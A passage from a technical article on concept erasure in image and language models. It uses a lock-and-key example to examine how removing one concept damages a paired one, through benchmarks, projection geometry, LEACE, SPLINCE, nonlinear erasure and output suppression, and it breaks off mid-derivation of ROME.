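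These stand for efficacy, generality and sensitivity. Confusingly, low efficacy and low generality are good, since they mean that the target and its paraphrases have gone, while high sensitivity is good because the partner has survived. The benchmark combines the three in a harmonic mean, with the first two reversed:

$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-\mathrm{Eff}} + \dfrac{1}{100-\mathrm{Gen}} + \dfrac{1}{\mathrm{Sens}}}.$$

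The generality score is reliable only if the paraphrases are accurate. The benchmark lists "pin" as a paraphrase of "needle" and "viewfinder" as a paraphrase of "camera", so a model that loses pins along with needles gets a better score.

The combined score also makes it hard to see how much of the damage fell on the partner. A *damage ratio* shows this directly, by dividing the partner's loss by the target's:

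$$\text{damage ratio} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{after}}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the removal did not harm the partner, and 1 means it harmed both concepts equally. Amara and colleagues do not calculate this ratio, but it can be calculated from their averages for binomial pairs. With MACE, the partner loses 88.5 − 70.7 = 17.8 points and the target loses 88.3 − 11.3 = 77.0, so the ratio is 17.8 / 77.0 = 0.23. The table also includes AdvUnlearn and Receler.

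| Model | Target accuracy (%) | Partner accuracy (%) | Harmonic mean | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.3 | 88.5 | 15.4 | – |
| MACE | 11.3 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 0.23 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.3 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 0.30 |
| Receler | 10.3 | 57.5 | 75.0 | 0.40 |

MACE and Receler have nearly the same harmonic mean because Receler removes paraphrases more thoroughly, which offsets the greater damage it does to the partner. The damage ratio differs between them, but the benchmark gives margins of ±5.3 for MACE's partner accuracy and ±9.2 for Receler's, so their ranking is uncertain.

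The ratio is erratic when a method barely removes the target, because the denominator is then small, so the two losses should appear beside it. A ratio computed from averages also hides differences between pairs. For example, removing "lock" with MACE cut accuracy on "key" from 98% to 50%, while removing "cup" cut accuracy on "saucer" only from 87% to 74%.

### The CARE score

Kim and colleagues measure one partner at a time. For each target they choose a concept $w^\star$ that should survive, such as "stars" for Van Gogh, and generate $S$ pictures from prompts like "a calm depiction of stars". CLIP then compares each picture $x_s$ with the partner's name and with a set $O$ of 80 unrelated object labels from COCO. The CARE score is the share of pictures for which the partner comes first:

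$$\mathrm{CARE} = \frac1S \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{CLIP}(x_s, w^\star) = \max_{w \in \{w^\star\} \cup O} \mathrm{CLIP}(x_s, w)\Big].$$

Random guessing would score about 1 in 81. To validate the measure, human annotators checked pictures of people, stars and fresh water from five models, and the CARE score had a correlation of 0.905 with the share of pictures in which they found the concept. This is good evidence that the score detects large losses, though it covers only 15 combinations of concept and model. The main exception was a method called STEREO, which scored low on "person" although the annotators could often make out a figure. Kim and colleagues explain that the figures were badly degraded, so the score reflects image quality as well as whether the concept is present.

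### How far to trust the judge

The CARE score depends on CLIP, so Kim and colleagues recomputed it with SigLIP, a similar encoder trained with a different loss. They conclude that the methods keep their relative order, but the AdvUnlearn scores in their table contradict this. AdvUnlearn scores 0.36 under CLIP, the second lowest of eleven models, and 0.80 under SigLIP, the highest and far above the unedited model's 0.47. The 0.80 may be a misprint, perhaps for 0.08, since the text lists AdvUnlearn among the weakest under both encoders.

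Even if the entry is a misprint, correcting it would not fully support the claim. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.26 as printed, 0.60 without AdvUnlearn, and 0.66 if the entry should be 0.08. STEREO ranks last under CLIP, with 0.11 against 0.89 for the older method ESD, but scores higher than ESD under SigLIP, 0.28 to 0.23. Some of the CLIP scores also differ from those in the paper's main table. RECE, another method, has 0.96 in one set and 0.83 in the other.

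SigLIP may be less accurate than CLIP here, since it ranks "person" first for fewer than half of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 97% for CLIP. The human annotations also support CLIP. Large differences in the CARE score are therefore credible where people have confirmed them, but small ones may depend on the encoder.

Paired concepts are harder for CLIP to tell apart than a person and a pizza. The work on co-occurrence showed that CLIP recognises an object more reliably in its usual surroundings, and may match those surroundings to the object's name even when the object is missing. CLIP might therefore classify a picture of a lock without a key as a key, especially if "lock" is not among the competing labels. After locks are removed from the model, a well-drawn key could also score lower because its usual surroundings are gone.

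Hand-labelled pictures offer a way to correct for this. Let $a$ be the share of pictures with a key in which the judge finds one, and $b$ the share of pictures without a key in which it wrongly finds one. If the true share of pictures with keys is $p$, the judge will report

$$q = ap + b(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

If $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.30, a reported 50% means that only about 31% of the pictures contain keys. Researchers should estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for the unedited and the edited model, because removing locks changes the backgrounds and may change both rates.

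### Perplexity in language models

With text, researchers can skip the judge and measure how well the model predicts passages about each concept. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so it is low for text that the model predicts well. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, use it to define a damage ratio between the forget set $f$ and any evaluation set $e$:

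$$\text{damage ratio} = \frac{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}.$$

Because of the logarithms, this equals the rise in average loss on the text to be kept divided by the rise on the text to be forgotten. If unlearning "lock" raises perplexity from 10 to 40 on text about locks and from 10 to 20 on text about keys, the ratio is $\log 2/\log 4 = 0.5$. A value above 1 means that unlearning raised the loss more on the text to be kept than on the text to be forgotten. The passages about the partner should not mention the target, because a good removal of "lock" should make a sentence about a key turning in a lock less predictable, and the resulting rise in loss should not count as damage to "key".

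Higher perplexity does not always mean lost knowledge. Su and colleagues checked this in one case, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent (training that makes the forgotten text less likely). They wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and found that accuracy fell most where perplexity had risen most. But the model still answered 52% of the questions about the forgotten passages correctly, down from 61%. The method also looks more selective when measured by accuracy than by perplexity. Perplexity rose 4.97-fold on the forgotten passages and 3.49-fold on others about the same topic, which gives a damage ratio of about 0.78. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages and 3.6 points on the others, which gives a ratio of 0.39. Damage ratios are therefore comparable only when they come from the same kind of measurement.

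### Prompts that mention both concepts

A partner may survive when a prompt names it alone and fail when the target appears beside it. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, test for this by joining two questions into one prompt, for instance a question about Harry Potter, which the model should have forgotten, and a question about another series of novels. They score the second answer by how much of the original model's answer it reproduces:

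$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the original answer}}.$$

After gradient ascent, the score was 0.31 when the question was asked alone and 0.14 when it was part of the joint prompt. This comparison lacks a control because Hu and colleagues do not report how the unedited model scores on joint prompts. Any model may answer a question more briefly when it has to answer another as well.

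Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, supply that control. They use questions about invented authors, some of whom the model should forget. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the scores for a retained question when it comes first or second in a mixed prompt, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ the same for a forgotten question. Then

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \frac{R_1+R_2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{FIS} = \frac{F_1+F_2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{SEPS} = \max(\mathrm{RIS}-\mathrm{FIS},\,0).$$

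The retain inclusion score (RIS) measures how well the model still answers what it should, and the forget inclusion score (FIS) measures how much it reveals of what it should not. RIS minus FIS is 1 when the separation is perfect. The best of ten methods reached 0.28 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors. Another method did well on separate questions, with 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for retained knowledge, but scored only 0.04 on mixed prompts.

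Prompts with two retained questions help explain the failures. Methods that train the model to reply "I don't know" often made it refuse the second question even when neither question concerned a forgotten author, so much of their failure came from training on single questions. With methods that train for unpredictable answers, the answer to a retained question became as poor as the answer to a forgotten one when the two were asked together. Only this second kind of failure shows the forgotten material interfering with knowledge the model should keep.

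Neither benchmark specifically tests paired concepts. BLUR's retained questions are deliberately unrelated to the forgotten material, and one prompt puts Euler's theorem next to a question about a virus. Hu and colleagues mention a more telling test, which is to ask a model that should have forgotten biological weapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. The toxin in Botox is relevant to both medicine and biological weapons. They also tested the effect of merely mentioning a forgotten term, by substituting one for a wrong option in MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed roughly the same for most methods but fell from 61% to 50% for RMU, although the correct answers had not changed.

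### Isolation tests inside the model

Tests of outputs can't show whether a removal method reached the partner's representation or only disturbed a later step. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test of whether an intervention on a model's activations changes one attribute of a thing and leaves its others alone. While the model processes a prompt about Paris, they replace a candidate feature $F$ with the value it takes in a prompt about Tokyo. If $F$ encodes only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score for an attribute is

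$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}),$$

where Cause is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes to the new value, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes stay as they were. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, and so scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues point out that a perfect score may be impossible because the model itself may not store two attributes separately. Some attributes also depend on each other logically: moving a city to another country may oblige the model to change its continent.

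Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) add a test closer to erasure in *SAEBench*. In targeted probe perturbation, they train a probe for each of several concepts, zero the sparse-autoencoder latents most relevant to one concept, and measure how far each probe's accuracy falls. Ideally, only the probe for the removed concept loses accuracy. They prefer zeroing to steering because changing a few latents by a large amount can change the output even when most of the concept is stored elsewhere.

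For locks and keys, the probes need balanced data, with equal numbers of examples containing a lock, a key, both and neither. Otherwise the probe for "key" may partly detect locks, and will then lose accuracy when the lock concept is removed, even if the model's representation of keys is intact. The same benchmark includes a test based on this problem, called spurious correlation removal. A probe learns to recognise a profession from data in which profession and gender coincide. If zeroing the gender latents improves the probe's accuracy on profession, those latents represented gender fairly separately from profession.

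### A sound test for one pair

A test of "lock" and "key" should separate damage to the partner from other things that can go wrong. Five kinds of prompt do most of the work:

| Prompt after removing "lock" | Desired picture | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "a padlock" | no lock | incomplete removal |
| "a brass key on a table" | a good key, no lock | damage to the partner, or leakage |
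| "a key in a lock" | a good key, no lock | interference from the target's name, or leakage |
| "a kettlebell on a table" | a good kettlebell | damage to things that look like a padlock |
| "a teapot on a table" | a good teapot | general damage |

The kettlebell is a useful control because it is shaped roughly like a padlock but rarely appears with one. If erasing padlocks damages kettlebells as much as keys, co-occurrence is probably not the main cause. The unrelated control should be about as hard to draw as the partner. Amara and colleagues used a hot-air balloon and a house, which CLIP recognised 100% of the time both before and after the erasures they list. This rules out a general collapse, but mild damage might not show up in objects that are so easy to draw.

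As a further control, engineers can remove an unrelated concept, such as "teapot", from a fresh copy of the model, using the same method just as thoroughly. Any loss in keys then shows how much the method harms keys regardless of the pairing. Where practical, they should also compare the edited model with one retrained without the target.

The test should run in both directions, because the two concepts may depend on each other unequally. In the earlier example of 1,000 text windows, half of the windows with "lock" also contained "key", but only 40% of the windows with "key" also contained "lock". Amara and colleagues list each pair in only one direction.

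Random variation also affects the measured damage. Ten prompts with ten random seeds each, about what EraseBench uses, give 100 pictures per concept. If the true success rate is 70%, the measured rate will typically be within about nine points of it, and the real uncertainty is larger because pictures from the same prompt resemble each other. Using the same prompts and seeds before and after the edit reduces the noise. If the method involves training, engineers should also repeat the erasure.

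A model may still draw recognisable keys after erasure but draw them badly. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score pictures for distortion and beauty. After AdvUnlearn removed "lock", the distortion score (higher means less distortion) fell from 85 to 66 while the beauty score stayed at 77, so a single measure of quality could have missed the harm. They also showed people pairs of pictures from before and after erasure and asked them to compare overall quality, distortion and fit to the text. People preferred the originals on all three, though their preference on fit was weaker for the method UCE.

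The test prompts must not be among the examples engineers used to protect or repair the partner. When Ko and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the knowledge holes they had found, its average grade on the questions near the forget set rose from 3.5 to 7.5, slightly above the original model's 7.3. But a new search still found questions on which the fine-tuned model averaged 1.5.

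## What geometry allows when two concepts share a direction

When a model's directions for two concepts overlap, linear algebra puts an exact price on deleting one of them. Let the unit vector $v$ be the target's direction, $u$ the partner's, and $\rho = u^\top v$ their cosine. The most common edit is *orthogonal projection*, which subtracts from every activation vector its component along $v$:

$$P = I - vv^\top.$$

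Applied to the partner's direction, it gives $Pu = u - \rho v$. The squared length of what remains is

$$\|Pu\|^2 = 1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2.$$

Because the loss depends on the square of $\rho$, a modest overlap does little damage. At a cosine of 0.42, which the averaging method produced in the earlier lock and key example, the partner keeps 91% of its length. The loss rises steeply as $\rho$ approaches 1. The sign of $\rho$ makes no difference, so the projection damages a partner that points almost opposite to the target as badly as one that points almost the same way.

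| Cosine ρ | Partner's length after orthogonal projection | Smallest amplification if the partner stays whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

These lengths describe activations, and a shorter key direction does not necessarily mean worse keys. A later layer may still read the shortened direction correctly, or it may need the full length to cross some threshold.

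### Keeping the partner whole

The last column of the table belongs to a different edit, an *oblique projection*. Orthogonal projection treats everything along $v$ as lock, including the part that the key put there. An oblique projection first allows for the key's share and subtracts only the rest:

$$P = I - \frac{v\,(v - \rho u)^\top}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Multiplying out confirms that $Pv = 0$ and $Pu = u$. So $P$ removes the lock direction $v$ and leaves unchanged the key direction $u$ and any vector perpendicular to both.

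The catch is amplification. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that no linear map can do this without stretching some other direction. Write the partner as $u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$, where $s$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. If the map sends $v$ to zero and leaves $u$ alone, then all of $u$ has to come from $s$, so

$$Ps = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

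The map therefore lengthens $s$ by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the oblique projection above attains this minimum. When $|\rho| = 1$, $s$ does not exist because the two concepts lie on one line, so a linear map that removes either concept removes both.

Amplification matters because it also enlarges anything else that lies along $s$. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.99 and that the direction for "door" has a component of 0.1 along $s$. After the edit, a door adds about 0.7 to the model's reading for keys. Random variation along $s$ also grows by a factor of seven. The oblique projection recovers no information that the orthogonal one destroys, because both discard the component along $v$. It scales up the key's remaining trace and the noise together, so the trace stays small relative to the noise. The scaling still helps when the later layers are tuned to a key signal of normal size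 and will not be retrained.

An engineer can also settle for a compromise. Let $\delta$ be the change in the partner's direction, $\epsilon$ the length of target that survives, and $K$ the largest amplification the model can tolerate. Samanta and colleagues show that

$$\delta + |\rho|\,\epsilon \;\ge\; 1 - K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $K = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.13, so a nearly clean separation may be possible. At $\rho = 0.99$ it is 0.72, so removing the target completely must change the partner's direction by at least 72% of its length.

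### What LEACE guarantees

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows the direction $v$. Usually the engineer has only activations and labels, and must define removal by what someone could still detect. The standard method of this kind is *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). Let $X$ be the activation vector for a text, and let the label $Z$ record whether the text mentions a lock. The activations *linearly guard* the label if no linear classifier predicts $Z$ from $X$ better than a constant guess, under any convex loss function.

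Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the average activation is the same for texts with a lock as for texts without one. Equivalently, every component of $X$ has zero covariance with the label. Writing $\Sigma_{XZ}$ for the vector of those covariances, which points along the difference between the two averages, a linear map $P$ succeeds if and only if $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Many maps do. LEACE picks the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

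$$P = I - W^{+}\,\Pi\, W.$$

Here $W$ is a whitening transformation, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The matrix $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The result is generally an oblique projection.

A two-dimensional example in the paper shows why an oblique map can change the data less than an orthogonal one. Let $X_1$ and $Z$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability, and let $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Only $X_2$ carries information about $Z$. Both maps prevent a linear classifier from learning anything about $Z$. The orthogonal map sets $X_2$ to zero, which produces a mean squared change of 2. The oblique map replaces $X_2$ with $X_1$, which keeps the part of $X_2$ that is unrelated to $Z$ and reduces the mean squared change to 1.

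The choice of map has large effects in real models. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An orthogonal method with the same guarantee raised it to 3.24, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Much of the damage from the orthogonal method was therefore avoidable. In some models, however, LEACE amplified the activations from layer to layer until the computation broke down, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend in some of the orthogonal projection to stop it.

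### Why the guarantee does not cover the partner

LEACE keeps the total change small, but its definition doesn't specifically require preserving information about keys. Suppose that, for the 1,000 text windows in the earlier example, a model has one activation $L$ that is 1 when a window contains "lock" and another, $K$, that is 1 when it contains "key". Their directions are perpendicular, so deleting $L$ would leave $K$ unchanged. But this deletion would not satisfy LEACE, because a linear classifier could still use $K$ to guess whether a window contains "lock".

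LEACE sets $L$ to zero and replaces $K$ with $K - 0.47L$. The new key reading is still 1 for a key on its own, but it is 0.53 for a key beside a lock and −0.47 for a lock without a key. The average reading is 0.03 both in windows with a lock and in windows without, as the guarantee requires. But the model has lost part of its ability to recognise a key beside a lock, which is where keys most often appear, even though its directions for the two concepts never overlapped. The damage comes from the definition of removal combined with how often keys and locks appear together in the data.

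An engineer could delete $L$ and leave $K$ alone by fitting LEACE to balanced data, in which locks are equally common with and without keys. But the guarantee would hold only for balanced data, and in ordinary text a classifier could still guess locks from keys.

How much removing one concept damages the other depends on how closely the two are tied. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and then predicted each person's profession. Gender and profession are correlated, yet accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A biography contains many other clues to a person's profession. If a model's representation of keys has few features that are independent of locks, removing locks leaves less information for identifying keys.

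### Naming the partner in advance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the missing condition. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version), takes a second label $Y$ to protect, which for this pair would record whether the text mentions a key. It requires

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

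The activations must lose all covariance with locks while their covariance with keys stays exactly as it was. When both labels are yes-or-no, the solution has a familiar form. Let $a$ and $b$ be the unit vectors along $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ and $W\Sigma_{XY}$, the two covariance vectors after whitening, and let $\rho_W$ be their cosine. The smallest edit that satisfies both conditions is

$$P = I - W^{+}\,\frac{a\,(a - \rho_W b)^\top}{1-\rho_W^2}\,W,$$

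which is the oblique projection from before, carried out in whitened coordinates. If $\rho_W$ is zero it reduces to LEACE.

In the example of the 1,000 windows, $\rho_W$ equals the correlation between the words "lock" and "key", about 0.42. SPLINCE turns the key activation into $1.22\,(K - 0.47L)$. This restores its covariance with keys, but the individual values are still distorted. The activation is now 1.22 for a lone key, 0.65 for a key beside a lock and −0.57 for a lock without a key. SPLINCE also preserves the covariance that the lock activation had with keys because the two words occur together. It gives the lock activation the value $0.46\,(K - 0.47L)$, so a lone key now produces a faint signal where later layers detect locks. In an image generator, this could make locks appear in pictures of keys.

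LEACE and SPLINCE discard the same direction here, so neither keeps any information that the other loses. A retrained later layer could convert one output into the other. SPLINCE is useful because the rest of an edited model usually stays fixed and is tuned to signals of a certain size.

The two conditions contradict each other when $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and $\Sigma_{XY}$ are parallel. This happens if the two concepts always occur together, since their labels are then identical, or if the activations contain only a single mixed feature for both. When the vectors are nearly parallel, a solution exists but amplifies heavily. Only listed partners are protected, and protecting several is harder because the target's covariance vector must not be a weighted sum of theirs. If the list includes "door", "drawer" and "burglar" as well as "key", little may remain that is specific to "lock".

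### When the classifier is not linear

A concept can be detectable even if the average activation is the same in texts with and without it. If an activation is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal frequency in texts that mention a lock, and 0 in all others, both averages are zero and no linear classifier can fully separate the two groups. Squaring the activation separates them, because the square is 1 in every text that mentions a lock and 0 in the rest.

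A stricter definition of removal asks that no method whatever can detect the target. *Perfect* erasure in this sense has a price that depends on no algorithm, which *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states in terms of entropy, the average uncertainty about something in bits. Let $A$ be the concept to erase, $X$ the original representation and $X'$ the edited one. If $X'$ carries no information about $A$, then

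$$I(X';X) \le H(X \mid A).$$

An edit can preserve at most the information in $X$ that $A$ does not supply. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that each one determines whether the concept is present. It gives only an upper bound, which may be unreachable for some data.

For a pair, the same reasoning limits what can survive about the partner. An edited representation that contains no information about locks can carry at most $H(\text{key} \mid \text{lock})$ bits about keys. In the 1,000 windows, whether "key" appears carries 0.286 bits of information, or 0.233 bits once one knows whether "lock" appears. At least 0.054 bits, or 19% of the information about keys, must therefore be lost. This loss is the *mutual information* of the two words, which is their PMI averaged over all four combinations of present and absent. So for this definition of removal,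 the strong claim of inevitability is true, because co-occurrence alone sets the minimum damage and better geometry inside the model cannot lower it.

Existing methods fall short of perfect erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call the problem largely open. Their method learns an orthogonal projection that makes the distributions of activations with and without the target as close as possible, rather than matching only their averages. The engineer chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer removes the target more thoroughly but also removes more of everything else, and Saillenfest and Lemberger see no number that is best in every case.

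Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the target gradually to track how much useful information is lost. They measure what remains of the target by searching for any pair of smooth functions, one of the activations and one of the target label, that correlate with each other. In each round, they train an encoder to reduce that dependence while preserving dependence on the original activations and, if the engineer supplies one, on a label to keep. They found that nonlinear classifiers could still detect the target after earlier methods were applied, and that preventing this removes useful information. Less was lost in more capable language models, whose representations keep concepts more separate. This suggests that much of the loss from current methods is above the theoretical minimum.

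Engineers rarely know everything they should protect, so another method tries to reduce the damage by keeping edits close to natural activations. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) supposes that these activations occupy only a thin, curved region of the space, and that edits do less harm if they stay inside it. The method trains a small neural network to detect the target and finds the change that would most reduce the network's confidence. It then keeps only the part of that change along directions in which nearby natural activations also vary. Across 119 settings with text and images, adding this step to earlier methods left less of the target detectable, with little harm to other concepts. The strongest version beat Obliviator when both were allowed the same loss on those concepts.

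Habitual pairs could be a hard case for MANCE. It gives most weight to the directions in which neighbouring activations vary most. If the concepts "lock" and "key" are nearly always present or absent together, one of those directions will combine the two. An edit along that direction would stay among natural activations but remove "key" along with "lock". Avitan and colleagues do not single out such pairs.

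Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and erasing it would be about as hard as breaking the encryption.

### Silencing an output instead

All these edits remove something from the representation that the two concepts share. Samanta and colleagues compared them with a more limited edit, which leaves the representation intact and removes the target only from the model's output. They used an artificial network small enough that they could trace every feature's contribution.

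The input is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent (zero) 90% of the time and otherwise has a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder $E$ compresses the list into four numbers, and a decoder tries to restore it:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b).$$

With 16 features in four dimensions, some have to share directions, which is called superposition. In the main experiment, the researchers fixed the target and the partner at opposite ends of one axis, so $\rho = -1$. The network can still distinguish them because ReLU discards negative values. The partner's output responds to one end of the axis and the target's output responds to the other.

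They then removed the target from the same 30 networks in several ways. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input with the target scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Edit | Detection of target (AUROC) | Partner's squared error | Average error on all 15 other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Delete the target's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
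| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide the target's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train the target's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Deleting the direction more than doubled the partner's error. A network that always output zero for the partner would have an expected error of about 0.041, so the partner's output was no longer useful. The average error over all 15 retained outputs rose by only a fifth, so a broad score again hid harm to a partner.

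Silencing the target's output did not harm the partner. The design guarantees this result, so it is not a finding about learning: the encoder did not change, and every output has its own weights. The ideal response to the researchers' penalty on the target's output is to divide that output by 17. This shrinks the output, but inputs with the target would still score higher than those without, so detection would be as good as before. Training went further and pushed nearly all of the target's outputs below the ReLU threshold, where they became zero.

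### One number brings the target back

The suppressed networks still computed a useful score for the target just below that threshold. In a larger set of 100 networks with opposed pairs, Samanta and colleagues restored only the target's bias $b$ to its value before the suppression, without any retraining. This partly recovered detection, raising the average from 0.505 to 0.815. The networks caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained the target when the alarm threshold was set for about 1% false positives.

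A larger output isn't enough to show that the target concept has been recovered. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden score with its absolute value, which produced plenty of output but an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than guessing. The partner pushes the target's score further below zero than the target itself does, so taking the absolute value made the target's output largest when only the partner was present. Someone testing "lock" for leakage would make the same mistake if they counted any increase in locks as recovered knowledge without checking prompts where no lock belongs.

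Restoring the bias worked less well in other designs. With an extra trainable layer, detection reached only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In networks that had learned their own encoders, it rose from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 originally. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, detection did not need restoring because the suppressed output, though tiny, still ranked the inputs almost exactly as before, with an AUROC of 0.851.

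### Training the other outputs can weaken the target

Suppression was more thorough when the researchers let the encoder change too. The length of the target's vector in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the old bias then had no effect. To find the cause, they unfroze the encoders of the 30 suppressed networks and continued training in three ways.

Training only the target's own output, with its suppression penalty, left the vector at 0.176. Training only the 15 other outputs, with the target's output dropped from the loss, shrank it to 0.0025. When the other outputs were trained on inputs that never contained the target, the vector stayed at exactly 0.2. The vector shrank because the target's presence in the inputs disturbed the other outputs.

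Samanta and colleagues explain this with a formula. Let $e$ be the target's vector in the encoder, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its strength, and $n$ the number of features. If the target occurs independently of the other features and the rest of the network stays fixed, the loss on the other outputs is

$$L(e) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, e^\top H e,$$

where $H$ measures how strongly a disturbance along each direction reaches those outputs. The extra term is never negative. To the other outputs the target is pure noise, and training lowers their loss by shrinking it.

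For concepts that often occur together, the argument partly reverses. A lock is evidence of a key, so some of the lock's contribution helps the network restore keys, and training on keys favors keeping that part. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fails for correlated features. Prieto and colleagues found the same effect, constructive interference, between "Beatles" and the band members' names. After one of two paired concepts is removed, continued training on the other might therefore preserve traces of the removed one that it would erase if the two were unrelated. Nobody has tested this in the toy network.

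The target concept had faded but could still be partly detected. A linear probe of the hidden layer scored 0.508, close to chance, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before the removal. Adding random noise equal to a tenth of the usual magnitude of the hidden layer's activations lowered the tree probe's score to 0.506. The remaining signal was weak and easily disrupted, but an attacker with access to the activations without added noise could still have used it. The researchers describe the tree probe as exploratory.

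### How far the toy network resembles a lock and a key

The network has 16 artificial features that occur independently, so the target and its partner appear together in only 1% of inputs, which makes them almost the opposite of a habitual pair. Opposed directions suit concepts that rarely occur together, because their contributions cancel when both are present. When Samanta and colleagues let networks learn their own directions, opposed pairs emerged in 13 of 240 runs with independent features and in 116 of 240 when the two features never occurred together. The work on co-occurrence suggests that "lock" and "key" would point partly the same way. The linear results hold for either sign of $\rho$, but the suppression experiments covered only cosines from 0 down to −1. With $\rho$ close to $+1$, ReLU could no longer separate the concepts by sign, and the partner's output would respond to the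 target even before any edit.

The researchers also did not establish the effect in a language model. They ran a small artificial transformer in which restoring a bias raised the target's average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias always raises its probability, and they draw no conclusions from this result.

### Suppression and removal

The toy network does show that an edit can silence a target completely without harming its partner, even when the two share a single line and no linear map could separate them. This works because the edit comes after the point where the two concepts separate. Removal has to act earlier, on what they share, and there the damage to the partner depends on how much the directions overlap, how often the concepts occur together, or both.

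How well suppression works in a given model depends on whether the model represents the target separately anywhere. A language model does this for single words, since every token has its own stored output vector. An engineer can use these vectors to make "lock" unlikely without changing the vector for "key", although the model may then write "latch" or describe the mechanism. An image generator has no output reserved for locks. It depicts everything with the same pixels, so an engineer must suppress locks in layers that also represent keys, which again risks damaging the model's ability to draw keys.

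Suppression also lets anyone who can alter the weights recover the target, as restoring the single bias showed. That may be acceptable to a company that runs a model on its own servers and only wants to stop it from drawing locks. But a developer who publishes the weights and needs the knowledge removed can't rely on suppression.

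## Closed-form edits in language and image models

The linear edits described so far act on a model's activations. A *closed-form edit* instead changes the weights, using a formula to calculate the new matrix without a training loop. The change stays in the model when a developer publishes it. The best-known formula comes from work on correcting facts in language models.

### A matrix as a store of associations

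Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject (here, "Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal activation at a time. Restoring the output of a middle-layer MLP at the last token of the subject's name brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention there brought back only 1.6.

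They therefore treat the second matrix of such an MLP, $W$, as a memory. Its input is a *key* vector $k$, which identifies a subject such as "cup", and its output is a *value* vector $v$, which encodes the information the model has stored about cups. (These keys are unrelated to attention keys.) For every stored association, $Wk \approx v$.

One matrix holds a great many associations, so an edit has to change one and disturb the rest as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the stored keys and those of $V$ their values. Let $k_B$ be the key of the subject to edit and $v_*$ its new value. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), finds the matrix $\hat W$ that minimises

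$$\|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_B = v_*.$$

The solution is

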